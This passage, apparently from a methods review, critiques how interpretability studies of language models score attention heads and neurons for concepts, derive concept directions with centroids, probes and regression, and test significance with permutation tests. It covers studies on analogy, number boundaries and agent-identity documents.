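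No head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next", while the highest score for verbal concepts, which in this preprint were translation, antonym and category, was 0.75. The difference is even larger relative to the maximum possible scores. With 150 prompts per concept, the maximum is 0.82 for three concepts and 0.87 for two, so the best heads reached 92% of the maximum for verbal concepts and 18% for "previous" and "next".

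Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* concludes that the models solve these tasks without a shared, abstract representation of either concept.

The low scores, which reach at most 0.16, do not rule out heads that encode the concepts separately in each kind of task. Suppose a head perfectly separates "previous" from "next" within each kind of task but responds even more strongly to the kind of task. Similarity would be highest for pairs that share both concept and task, lower for other pairs from the same task, and lowest for pairs from different tasks. The head's concept score would be only 0.09.

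The comparison with verbal concepts is also uneven. Antonyms and translations are quite different tasks, while "previous" and "next" are opposites that use the same materials, so a head that encodes adjacency in general would group those two together and score about 0. The three presentations of "previous" and "next" also have less in common than three formats for antonyms, because recalling that Tuesday follows Monday is a different task from copying a word that follows an asterisk.

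Another experiment used letter-string puzzles, in which the model sees an alphabet and has to replace a letter with the one after it. The puzzles used the normal alphabet, alphabets with some letters moved, and an alphabet of symbols. If the heads shared a representation of ordered lists, similarity to the familiar-list prompts should have decreased gradually as more letters moved. Instead, each kind of task formed its own cluster. But the model answered only 35% of puzzles correctly with the normal alphabet and at most 15% with the others, so the gradual decrease could be missing simply because the model often failed to work out what the puzzle required.

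### Scoring one concept at a time

A score that covers all concepts favours heads that distinguish all of them. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may miss heads that encode a single concept, and suggest scoring each concept separately.

This could easily happen in their design. Suppose a head gives one output for antonym prompts and another for everything else, with small random variations. Same-concept pairs would all have high similarity, but so would many different-concept pairs, such as a synonym prompt and a plural prompt. Only the 29% of different-concept pairs that include an antonym prompt would have low similarity. The head's R would be 0.29 and its concept score 0.17, so a perfect antonym detector would rank far below a head that separates all seven concepts moderately well.

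A score for antonyms alone needs a different set of pairs:

- Mark pairs of two antonym prompts as 1.
- Mark pairs of an antonym prompt and another prompt as 0.
- Leave out pairs that contain no antonym prompt.

The detector's R is then 1. Marking the last group as 0 instead would bring R back to 0.25, because the prompts in those pairs are as similar to each other as two antonym prompts are. A researcher who wants to locate antonyms has no reason to penalise a head for treating the other relations alike.

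Only 7.6% of the remaining pairs are marked 1, so the highest possible score is 0.46. Concepts with equal numbers of prompts have the same maximum score. The researcher should also compute the score against each contrast concept separately, because a head could separate antonyms from the other relations on average while giving the same output for antonyms and synonyms.

### Accounting for several attributes at once

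A concept score and a format score can influence each other, as in the toy example. One way to separate them is partial correlation, which measures how well the concept predicts the similarities after removing what format can predict from both:

partial = (r_c − r_f × r_cf) / √((1 − r_f²)(1 − r_cf²))

Here r_c is the head's concept score, r_f is its format score, and r_cf is the correlation between the two design matrices. In the toy example r_cf is −0.5, because no pair shares both attributes. Head 2's concept score is −0.21, but its partial correlation is 0.43, which reflects the small trace of the concept in its similarities.

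The same adjustment raises head 1's format score from 0 to 0.85. A partial correlation describes only the variation that the other attribute leaves unexplained. The concept explains 69% of the variation in head 1's ranks, and format explains 73% of the remaining 31%, so the higher score doesn't mean that head 1 mostly encodes format.

Regression makes the attributes easier to compare because it estimates each attribute's contribution in the same units. In the toy example, it predicts each pair's rank by adding one amount if the pair shares a concept and another if it shares a format.

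| Estimate | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank of pairs that share neither | 1.5 | 2 |
| Added by a shared concept | 4 | 1 |
| Added by a shared format | 2 | 3.5 |

Both heads respond to both attributes, but concept matters more in head 1 and format matters more in head 2.

Partial correlation is a poor way to select format-invariant heads. Suppose two heads have a concept score of 0.3 in a large, balanced design where r_cf is 0, but one has a format score of 0 and the other 0.6. Their partial correlations are 0.3 and 0.375, so the head that responds strongly to format ranks higher. This happens because variation between formats lowers a head's ordinary concept score, while partial correlation removes that variation before computing the score. It is better to rank heads by the ordinary score and use regression to describe what the selected heads encode.

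Regression is most useful when the researcher can't balance an attribute. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared brain activity with small language models trained on an artificial language. At each brain location, the study regressed the brain's RDM on the RDMs of four trained models, with RDMs for an untrained model, stimulus length and experimental block as controls. The controls helped separate the geometry the models had learned from similarities due to their architecture or the experimental design.

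To search for a concept in a language model, a researcher can replace the brain's matrix with a unit's and use the concept, format and prompt length as predictors. It is useful to add the matrix of the same unit in an untrained copy of the model, which can capture similarities that come from the tokens alone. However, if two predictors are strongly correlated, regression can't show which one accounts for the variation they share.

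The same regression can also include competing hypotheses. For Li and Webb's prompts, one matrix would mark pairs with the same role and another pairs with the same token. Li and Webb instead averaged the similarity matrices of several heads, giving more weight to heads with larger causal effects, and described the pattern in the average. The mixed pattern they found for the heads that retrieve the answer could therefore mean that each head carries both role and token information, or that some heads carry role information and others carry token information. Running the regression on each head separately would distinguish these cases.

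### Graded predictions

Some concepts, such as size, vary by degree. We might expect the activations for "tiny" to be closer to those for "small" than to those for "huge". A design matrix can express this with intermediate values, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. PRIMER-e's *ANOSIM for ordered factors* describes a similar extension used by ecologists, which replaces the matrix of ones and zeros with one for groups that have a natural order.

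Comparing a graded matrix with a binary one requires care, because Spearman's correlation is higher when the pairs within a group are tied than when they are ordered at random. In the seven-concept design, a perfect head scores 0.60 against the binary matrix. Its expected score is only 0.37 against a graded matrix that also ranks every same-concept pair above every other pair but orders the pairs within each of those two groups at random.

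Schütt and colleagues recommend ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. Both matrices would then receive 0.37. Kendall's τₐ, an older alternative, also avoids favouring matrices with ties but takes much longer to compute. With a single binary matrix and no ties among the similarities, ρₐ ranks the heads in the same order as Spearman's ρ, so the choice between ρ and ρₐ matters only when comparing different matrices.

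### A boundary between 9 and 10

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compares graded matrices to test whether language models represent numbers as a continuum or group them by number of digits. In psychology, categorical perception means that two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary seem more different than two stimuli equally far apart on the same side.

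Cacioli tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. For each whole number from 4 to 20, he averaged the activations over four sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", then computed the cosine distances between numbers at each layer. He defined five candidate matrices, in which the predicted distance between numbers x and y is as follows:

- Linear: |x − y|.
- Continuous: |log x − log y|, so that 4 and 8 are as far apart as 10 and 20.
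- Categorical: 0 if both numbers have the same number of digits and 1 otherwise.
- Additive: the continuous distance, plus 1 if the numbers have different numbers of digits.
- Multiplicative: the continuous distance, increased by a fixed proportion if the numbers have different numbers of digits.

Cacioli mainly compared the continuous and additive matrices. The additive one fit better in all six models at every one of the 15 to 23 layers he had designated as primary. He repeated the test with numbers from 70 to 130, where the boundary is at 100, and with temperatures, where the boundary between cold and hot is about 22°C. The table gives the average correlation for the additive matrix minus that for the continuous matrix. Its last column, from a regression, gives the share of variation in distance at the first boundary that digit count explains beyond what the continuous distance explains.

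| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Cold–hot boundary | Extra variation explained at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 | 5.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 | 14.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 | 7.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 | 26.7% |

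The additive matrix ranks every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that doesn't, and orders the pairs within each group by continuous distance. With natural logarithms, the closest pair that crosses the boundary, 9 and 10, has a distance of 0.11 + 1 = 1.11, while the farthest pair that doesn't, 4 and 9, has a distance of 0.81. Adding any amount above about 0.71 would give the same ranks and therefore the same result.

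The additive matrix makes the step from 9 to 10 about 11 times as large as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, but the step measured in the models was only 1.4 to 2.3 times as large. A better rank correlation is evidence of a boundary effect but does not confirm its size, so the regression is more informative here.

Cacioli gives no scores for the categorical and linear matrices. The categorical scores would matter most at 100, where the continuous matrix's best correlation is only 0.14 to 0.44, depending on the model. Digit count alone might fit those activations as well as the additive matrix does.

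The advantage at 100 is about 4 to 14 times the advantage at 10. Cacioli attributes this to a larger change in the form of the numbers, but the room for improvement also differs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the continuous matrix reached a correlation of 0.92 at the first boundary, so no other matrix could have beaten it there by more than 0.08.

Several controls support the importance of digit count. For the numbers 11 to 19, with an arbitrary boundary at 15, the continuous matrix fit better in every model. With a boundary at 150, the additive matrix's advantage was no more than 0.042. A control with invented words gave a less clear result. Cacioli gave the models 17 words such as "glorp" in a stated order and placed a boundary at an arbitrary position. The additive matrix still had an advantage of 0.012 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.017 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about half its advantage for real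 numbers with a boundary at 10. Much of the small effect at 10 in these two models may therefore be unrelated to digits.

The temperature results are also difficult to interpret. Cacioli concludes that a difference in meaning produces a boundary effect only when the form of the text also changes. But the temperatures ranged from −20°C to 100°C, so their form changed at other points, such as where the minus sign disappears, and those changes could hide an effect at 22°C. The logarithm is also undefined for temperatures of 0°C and below, so the continuous matrix can't have used exactly the same formula for temperatures as for numbers.

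The effect doesn't require a change in the number of tokens, because it also appears in the Llama models, whose tokenizer represents each of these numbers as a single token. The other models use more tokens for longer numbers. Cacioli suggests that a change in token count amplifies the effect, but at the boundary of 100 the two Llama models had larger effects than every other model except Phi-3.5-mini.

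Cacioli also asked the instruction-tuned models to classify the numbers, for instance as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers changed exactly at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, while the other three models showed no clear change near the boundary. How sharply a model's answers changed was unrelated to the strength of the boundary effect in its activations. A layer can therefore match a category matrix closely even if the model can't reliably name the category.

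## From selected units to a concept direction

A researcher who has found a head with a high concept score still doesn't know which direction its output moves when the concept changes. The researcher needs that direction to steer the model and to measure how strongly a new prompt expresses the concept.

### Why a similarity matrix doesn't contain the direction

If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, so for any two activations

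(Ru) · (Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u · v

Setting v equal to u shows that lengths don't change either, so rotating all of a head's outputs together leaves every cosine unchanged. For example, suppose one head produces (1, 0) for opposites and (0, 1) for plurals, while another produces (0, 1) for opposites and (−1, 0) for plurals. The second head's outputs are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, and the cosine between the two concepts is 0 in both heads. But the step from plurals to opposites is (1, −1) in the first head and (1, 1) in the second, which are at right angles. Two heads can therefore have identical similarity matrices and concept scores but unrelated concept directions.

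Multiplying all activations by the same number also preserves cosines, as Yao, Li and Liu point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), but stretching some dimensions more than others generally changes them.

### The difference between centroids

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the contrast category's centroid from the target category's:

v = μ_T − μ_C

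The projection of a new activation h onto this direction, v · h / |v|, measures how far the prompt lies towards the target.

The concept direction depends on which contrast class is subtracted. For example, a unit's first dimension might respond to any question about a relation between words, while its second distinguishes the relations. Suppose its centroids are (4, 1) for opposites, (4, −1) for synonyms and (0, 0) for weather reports. Subtracting the synonyms centroid from the opposites centroid gives (0, 2), while subtracting the weather centroid gives (4, 1). The cosine between these two "opposites directions" is only 0.24, because the second mostly represents whether the text asks about a relation between words.

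According to *Contrastive Projection* (2026), which presents a method for interpreting differences between activations, two items rarely differ in only one concept. The paper recommends averaging over several baselines that all differ from the target in the intended way, so that their other differences cancel out.

Unbalanced stimuli cause a similar problem. If 80% of the target prompts and 20% of the contrast prompts are in English, and the rest are in French, the centroid difference includes 0.6 of the step from French to English. In a unit where the language step is five times as long as the concept step, language contributes three times as much to the direction as the concept does. Crossing language with concept, so that both sets have the same proportion of English prompts, removes this contribution.

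Some studies have no contrast category and use the target centroid alone. This centroid still includes everything the activations have in common. If the shared component has length 10 and the concept component has length 1 and is orthogonal to it, the cosine between the centroid and the concept's own direction is only 0.10.

Even a well-chosen contrast gives a noisy direction if there are few prompts. In the earlier example of centroid noise, with 4,096 dimensions and 50 prompts per category, the estimated difference would have a cosine of only about 0.62 with a true difference of length 10. Comparing directions computed separately from two halves of the items shows how stable the estimate is.

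When the stimuli are minimal pairs, another option is to take the first principal component of the differences within pairs. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes both methods and notes that a principal component has no natural sign, so labelled examples are needed to tell which end represents the concept. The order of subtraction within pairs also matters, because principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the mean difference. If half the pairs differ by (2, 1) and half by (2, −1), the mean is (2, 0), which is the centroid difference. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is at right angles to the concept direction. If the subtraction is reversed in half of the pairs of each kind, the mean is 0 and the first component lies along the centroid difference.

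### Adding up the selected heads

Opiełka and colleagues compute a concept vector by summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, so the vector differs from prompt to prompt. To get a single steering vector for a concept in one format, they average each head's output over the concept's 50 prompts in that format, then add the averages. This gives three vectors per concept, one for each format.

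No contrast category is subtracted from these sums, so they can include whatever the heads produce for every concept. A researcher could isolate what is specific to antonyms by subtracting the average vector for the other six relations in the same format. Subtracting within each head and then summing gives the same vector as summing first and then subtracting.

Adding also gives more weight to heads with longer outputs, although the concept score does not depend on output length. The highest-scoring head may therefore have little influence on the concept vector. For example, if its concept difference has length 1 and another selected head's has length 5 in a perpendicular direction, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the second head's direction and only 0.20 with the first's.

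Adding the heads' vectors also makes sense only after the output projection, which puts every head's output into the coordinates of the residual stream. Before the projection, the first entry of one head's vector has no particular relation to the first entry of another's.

### Training a probe

A linear probe gives each activation h a score, w · h + b. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until target prompts tend to score above 0 and contrast prompts below it. The weights also form a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the categories.

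Unlike RSA, a probe can find a concept that contributes little to overall similarity. In the earlier example, a unit responded five times as strongly to language as to concept, and the concept score was 0. A probe that used only the concept's dimension would still classify every prompt correctly.

This sensitivity also makes overfitting easy. With 1,050 linearly independent activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can be found to reproduce any labelling of the prompts, even a random one, so only the probe's accuracy on new prompts is informative.

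Even a perfect probe can point in a different direction from the concept's effect on the activations. For example, a unit's first dimension might be the sum of a concept signal of 1 or −1 and an effect of prompt length, while its second dimension contains only the effect of length. If length is balanced across categories, the centroid difference is (2, 0). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second dimension from the first cancels the effect of length. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, and the probe weights the second dimension as heavily as the first, even though the second is unrelated to the concept.

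*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the centroid difference a pattern. The filter is the best direction for reading the concept, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird images whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

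The Fisher discriminant, a standard linear classifier, makes the relation between the two exact:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_C)

Here Σ_W is the covariance matrix within categories. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which prompts of the same category vary widely. With fewer prompts than dimensions, however, Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I:

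w(λ) = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ_T − μ_C)

A small λ gives a direction close to the probe's, and a very large λ gives the centroid difference. In the example, if the effect of length has a variance of 4, the direction is almost (1, −1) at a tiny λ, (2, −1) at λ = 4, and almost (1, 0) at λ = 400.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along this range for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for steering, and the best steering directions were closer to the centroid difference. They set λ relative to the average variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model. With λ fixed at 1, the Llama direction would be close to the centroid difference, while the Gemma direction would be near the probe end of the range.

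Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived concept directions from the model's computation. For a concept such as "located in France", they approximated the step from the subject's activation s (for "Paris") to the object's activation o (for "France") with a linear function, o = Ws + b. They estimated W from how small changes in s affected o in 20 prompts. An approximate inverse of this function gave the direction in subject activations that leads to "France".

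In Llama 2 7B, these directions identified the right object for 81% of new subjects. Linear probes (support vector machines) reached 73%, and plain averages of the activations for each object reached 70%. The gap between probes and averages widened when Chanin and colleagues used directions from each method to change the model's answer, with probes succeeding in 69% of cases and averages in 55%. These results aren't evidence against centroid differences in general, because Chanin and colleagues scaled each average to length 1 without first subtracting a contrast. A large shared component could therefore have made the averages for France and Germany almost identical, and replacing one with the other would then hardly change the activation.

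### From a vector back to the heads

Scalable Attention Module Discovery, which Su, Kempe and Ullrich introduced in *From Concepts to Components* (2025), works in the opposite order. It starts with a concept vector v and uses it to find the heads. The vector can be a centroid difference or the direction of a learned feature. The researcher runs a set of target prompts through the model, computes the cosine between v and each head's output a(ℓ,j) for every prompt, and averages:

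score(ℓ,j) = average over target prompts of cos(a(ℓ,j), v)

The heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". Su and colleagues looked for the "French" module in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of eight heads, using the vector of a learned feature and roughly 100 prompts that strongly activated that feature. Five heads, all from around layer 15 onwards, scored far above the rest. The modules for other concepts contained three to ten heads.

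This method runs the model once per prompt and does not need to compare prompts. But its score measures agreement with a chosen direction, so rotating a head's outputs changes the score. A head that separates French from English perfectly, but along a direction perpendicular to v, scores 0. A head that adds the same multiple of v to the residual stream for every prompt in any language scores 1, although its output contains no information about the language. Subtracting each head's average cosine over contrast prompts would detect the second kind of head.

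The layer that the vector comes from also matters. Su and colleagues typically take centroid differences from the final layer, where a concept may have a different direction than it had in earlier layers. Yao and colleagues warn against assuming that directions from two layers are comparable just because they have the same number of entries. A head in an early layer could therefore supply information that later layers convert into v, yet have a low cosine similarity with v. In practice, the method doesn't select only late heads. Most of the ten heads it selected for safety in Llama 2 7B Chat were in layers 11 to 18 of 32.

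The target prompts for "reasoning" raise a further problem. Su and colleagues averaged activations over 100 school maths problems without subtracting activations from a contrast category. The resulting vector may represent reasoning, but also numbers, word problems or the component shared by all activations, and heads that produce any of these could score highly.

### Ranking single neurons

Since the cosine of two single numbers shows only whether their signs match, neurons need a different ranking. With two categories, the natural choice is the difference in mean response, divided by a measure of its uncertainty. Welch's t does this:

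t = (mean_T − mean_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C)

where s² is the variance of the responses in a category and n is the number of stimuli.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this contrast from experiments that locate the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and computed t for every entry of the residual stream after every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 131,072 such entries (32 layers × 4,096 entries per layer). They kept the entries with the largest positive t values, in sets of 0.125% to 1% of the total, or about 160 to 1,310 entries in that model.

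Removing the top 0.125% of entries markedly reduced average performance on three language benchmarks across ten models (a standardised effect size of 0.8). Removing the same number of random entries had little effect (0.1). With the top 1% removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it still gave the usual ending after random removal.

Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and predictability, so contrasting the two can't isolate any one of these. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly separated them by also testing scrambled real words and grammatical sentences made of invented words. The selected units responded most to real sentences, as the brain's language areas do, and less to equations and computer code. This suggests that the units respond selectively to natural language, but it doesn't identify a narrower concept.

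Narrower contrasts gave less consistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic problems to find entries involved in demanding reasoning. They compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map to find entries involved in understanding other people's beliefs. Removing the selected entries produced the expected pattern of errors in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for beliefs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up with 11 language models and five vision-language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They found that removing entries with low activation sometimes hurt performance more than removing the selected ones. Removing entries selected for mathematics often hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than removing entries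 selected for beliefs.

The method may struggle partly because it examines one coordinate at a time. Suppose a concept moves the activation by 4 units, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each dimension moves by only 0.06, which gives an expected t of 0.7 with 240 stimuli per category. Along the concept's direction, t would be 44. Rotating the activations could put the whole effect into one dimension without changing the cosine similarities between them, so a neuron ranking can miss a concept that RSA or a probe detects.

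### Selecting dimensions before measuring separation

Some studies reduce each layer to a few dimensions and then measure how well those separate the categories. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". They averaged each layer's activations over tokens in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At each layer they kept the 15 dimensions that contributed most to the leading principal components of all 40 sentences. They then trained a probe on those dimensions and measured the Euclidean distance between the centroids of the two categories.

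In the Llama model, the probe's accuracy rose to 97.5%, or 39 of 40 sentences, in layers 12 to 16, and the centroid distance was also largest at layer 16. In the Gemma model, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell to around chance by the final layer, while the centroid distance grew until layer 25 and then dropped sharply. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers still contain the category but not in a linearly accessible form.

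One simpler explanation is that the selection kept dimensions with high variance, whether or not they distinguished idioms, so the information could be in some of the 1,137 dimensions of each Gemma layer that the probe never received. Another is that the selected dimensions may partly reflect sentence length, if the averages over tokens include massive activations.

The distance isn't divided by the spread within categories, so it can grow just because activations get larger in later layers. If the last recording came after the model's final normalisation, rescaling could also explain the sharp drop. Even if the categories didn't differ, the centroids of two sets of 20 sentences in 15 dimensions would be about 1.2 standard deviations apart by chance. Dividing the distance by the spread within categories and training a regularised probe on all dimensions would help decide between these explanations.

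Selecting dimensions by variance has one advantage: it doesn't use the category labels. If Bollepally and colleagues had chosen the 15 dimensions that best separated the categories across all 40 sentences and then tested the probe on the same sentences, even pure noise could have produced a high accuracy.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A single concept vector is useful only if the concept corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts do, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

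h ≈ b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

where b is constant and each x is the strength of one concept. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers use the name for several different claims. One is that changing a concept always moves the activation by the same vector, and another is that a linear probe can detect the concept. Success with a probe doesn't establish the first claim, as the example of prompt length shows.

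Some concepts have no single direction, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes as a limit of the hypothesis. The days of the week are a known example, because models can arrange them in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so no fixed vector means "next day". A similarity matrix would still show the circular order.

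The best direction can also depend on the context. For each of several neutral texts, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that most increased the probability of words related to a concept. When applied to another text, a direction kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment with the concept. This result is about the effect on the next word, so the activations could still represent the concept along a direction that is stable across texts.

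### Which directions count as orthogonal

The angle between two concept directions depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. We might expect a right angle if the concepts can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical number. The usual inner product is the dot product, and a more general form is uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71 under the dot product, but if the rows of M are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), their inner product is 0 and they are orthogonal.

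A model's outputs don't determine which choice is right. At the last layer, the probability of each next token depends on the dot product of the final activation λ with that token's output vector γ. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that we can replace these vectors with

ℓ = A⁻ᵀλ and g = A(γ − γ₀)

for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀. The matrices cancel in the product ℓ · g, and subtracting γ₀ lowers every token's score by the same amount, so no probability changes. The angles between activations, however, can change considerably.

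Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) use this freedom to define a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. The inner product also connects probes with steering, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes. If the inner product has matrix M, the steering direction v corresponds to the probe weights Mv. The Fisher discriminant has this form, with Σ_W⁻¹ as M and the centroid difference as v.

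Yao and colleagues attribute to Golechha and co-workers the objection that concept directions can be nearly orthogonal without reflecting anything the model has learned. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, and whitening can make non-orthogonal directions orthogonal. A small cosine between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as independent. Directions computed in the same way from shuffled labels would provide a baseline.

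Concept scores also depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that certain changes to an attention head's weights alter its query and key vectors, which determine how much attention each token receives, but leave the model's outputs the same. A similar argument applies to a head's output before the projection. Multiplying that output by an invertible matrix and the projection by its inverse changes nothing downstream, but it can change the cosines between prompts and therefore the head's concept score. A score computed after the projection stays the same because the two matrices cancel.

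## Testing whether a separation is more than chance

Two sets of prompts will produce somewhat different activations even in a unit that does not respond to the concept. To rule out chance, a researcher has to know how high such a unit could score. The standard formulas for correlations are misleading here because pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

If the 550,725 pairs from 1,050 prompts were independent, the correlation between two unrelated tables would have a standard deviation of 1/√550,725, or 0.0013, and a correlation of 0.003 would be significant (p = 0.03). But an unusual word in one prompt may lower that prompt's similarity to all 1,049 others, and this calculation would treat that single accident as 1,049 independent observations.

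A test that treats pairs of prompts as independent can make a chance separation look significant. Suppose a head has only two possible outputs, each produced by half the prompts for reasons unrelated to the concepts, and the prompts are split equally between two concepts. The test would give a p-value below one in a million for about one such head in 200. In a model with 5,120 such heads, about 25 would pass that threshold.

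Rewordings cause false positives even at ordinary thresholds. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 100 items with ten wordings each, and the head's output depends only on the item. The concept score would then be significant at the 5% level about 55% of the time. Leaving out pairs of prompts that share an item lowers this to 32%, still far above the intended 5%.

Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

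### Shuffling the labels

The Mantel test, a type of permutation test, avoids this error by shuffling prompts instead of pairs:

1. Compute the unit's concept score.
2. Shuffle the concept labels among the prompts and build a new design matrix from the shuffled labels.
3. Compute the unit's score against the new matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

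The resulting p-value estimates how often a score this high would occur if the labels were arbitrary. The unit's similarities never change, so any dependence among them affects the shuffled scores too. Building the matrix from labels also keeps it consistent, because if prompts 1 and 2 share a label and so do prompts 2 and 3, then prompts 1 and 3 must share it. Shuffling the 550,725 entries individually would break this rule and bring back the original error.

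In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) applied the test to a vision network. They used 50 photographs of indoor scenes to find which layers reflect where a person could walk. They ran 5,000 shuffles, so the p-value can't fall below 1/5,001, or about 0.0002.

Labels should move only between prompts that would be interchangeable if the unit did not encode the concept. For example, suppose 40 of 50 prompts about opposites are open-ended and 10 are multiple-choice, while 10 of 50 prompts about plurals are open-ended and 40 are multiple-choice. A head that encodes only the format would have a concept score of 0.35. If labels move freely between formats, almost no shuffle will match this score, so the head will appear to encode the concept. If labels move only within each format, 40 open-ended prompts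 will still have the label "opposites" after every shuffle, so every shuffled score will also be 0.35 and p will be 1.

Restricted shuffling also helps when the design is balanced. Free shuffling creates imbalances that the real design doesn't have, which widen the range of chance scores and can hide a real effect. For Opiełka and colleagues' design, restricted shuffling would mean shuffling the seven concept labels within each format's 350 prompts. If a set contains several wordings of an item, each shuffle should give them all the same label.

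A significant concept score doesn't show that the model represents a concept the same way across formats. To test this, the researcher can score only pairs of prompts in different formats and keep each concept's prompts together when shuffling. The shuffle then changes which concept in one format is matched with which concept in the other. Seven concepts in two formats allow 5,040 matchings, but with two concepts there are only two matchings, so p can't fall below 0.5.

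### The smallest possible p-value

A small design may be unable to produce a significant result. There are 70 ways to choose four prompts out of eight, but swapping the category names leaves the design matrix unchanged, so there are only 35 distinct splits. If the real split has the highest score, p is 1/35, or about 0.029, which is the smallest value possible. With three prompts in each category, there are ten splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.

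Restricting the shuffles further reduces the number of distinct splits. If each category of four prompts contains two open-ended and two multiple-choice prompts, shuffling within formats gives 18 distinct splits and a smallest p-value of 0.056. Running 10,000 shuffles wouldn't help, because they would only repeat the same 18 splits.

A design matrix with graded predictions can distinguish more arrangements, up to one for every order of the stimuli. Nili and colleagues still consider the 720 orders of six stimuli too few, and their software requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

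### Fifteen documents and 84 distances

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) used both a test over pairs and a permutation test. He studied whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents an AI agent's identity consistently when the description of it is reworded. The original description was a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that sets out the agent's priorities, memory and style of reasoning. He wrote seven paraphrases of it and compared them with seven documents of similar length and layout about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach.

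He averaged the activations over all tokens of each document and computed cosine distances at three layers. The eight versions of the identity document form 28 pairs with one another and 56 pairs with the controls.

| Layer | Mean distance within the identity | Mean distance to controls | p, Welch's test over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 1.4 × 10⁻³³ |
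| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 2.8 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Welch's test assumes that the 84 distances are independent, but they come from only 15 documents. One unusual control document would increase eight of them at once. The p-values in the table are therefore far too small.

In the permutation test, none of 10,000 shuffles exceeded the observed difference, which Vasilenko reports as p < 10⁻⁴. He doesn't say whether he shuffled documents or distances. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight documents out of 15, so shuffling documents can't give a p-value below 1/6,435, or about 0.00016. That would still be strong evidence against chance, but it is more than 20 orders of magnitude larger than the p-value from Welch's test.

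Because all eight versions express a single identity, even a valid p-value would show only that paraphrases of this document resemble one another more than they resemble the controls, not that identity documents have any special property. Vasilenko checked for such a property by paraphrasing a control agent's document, and those paraphrases also clustered tightly. He concludes that such clustering is a general property of language models. The original agent's versions were closer together than the control agent's, but the original agent's document was also about four times as long. With only two agents, we can't separate the effects of identity and length.

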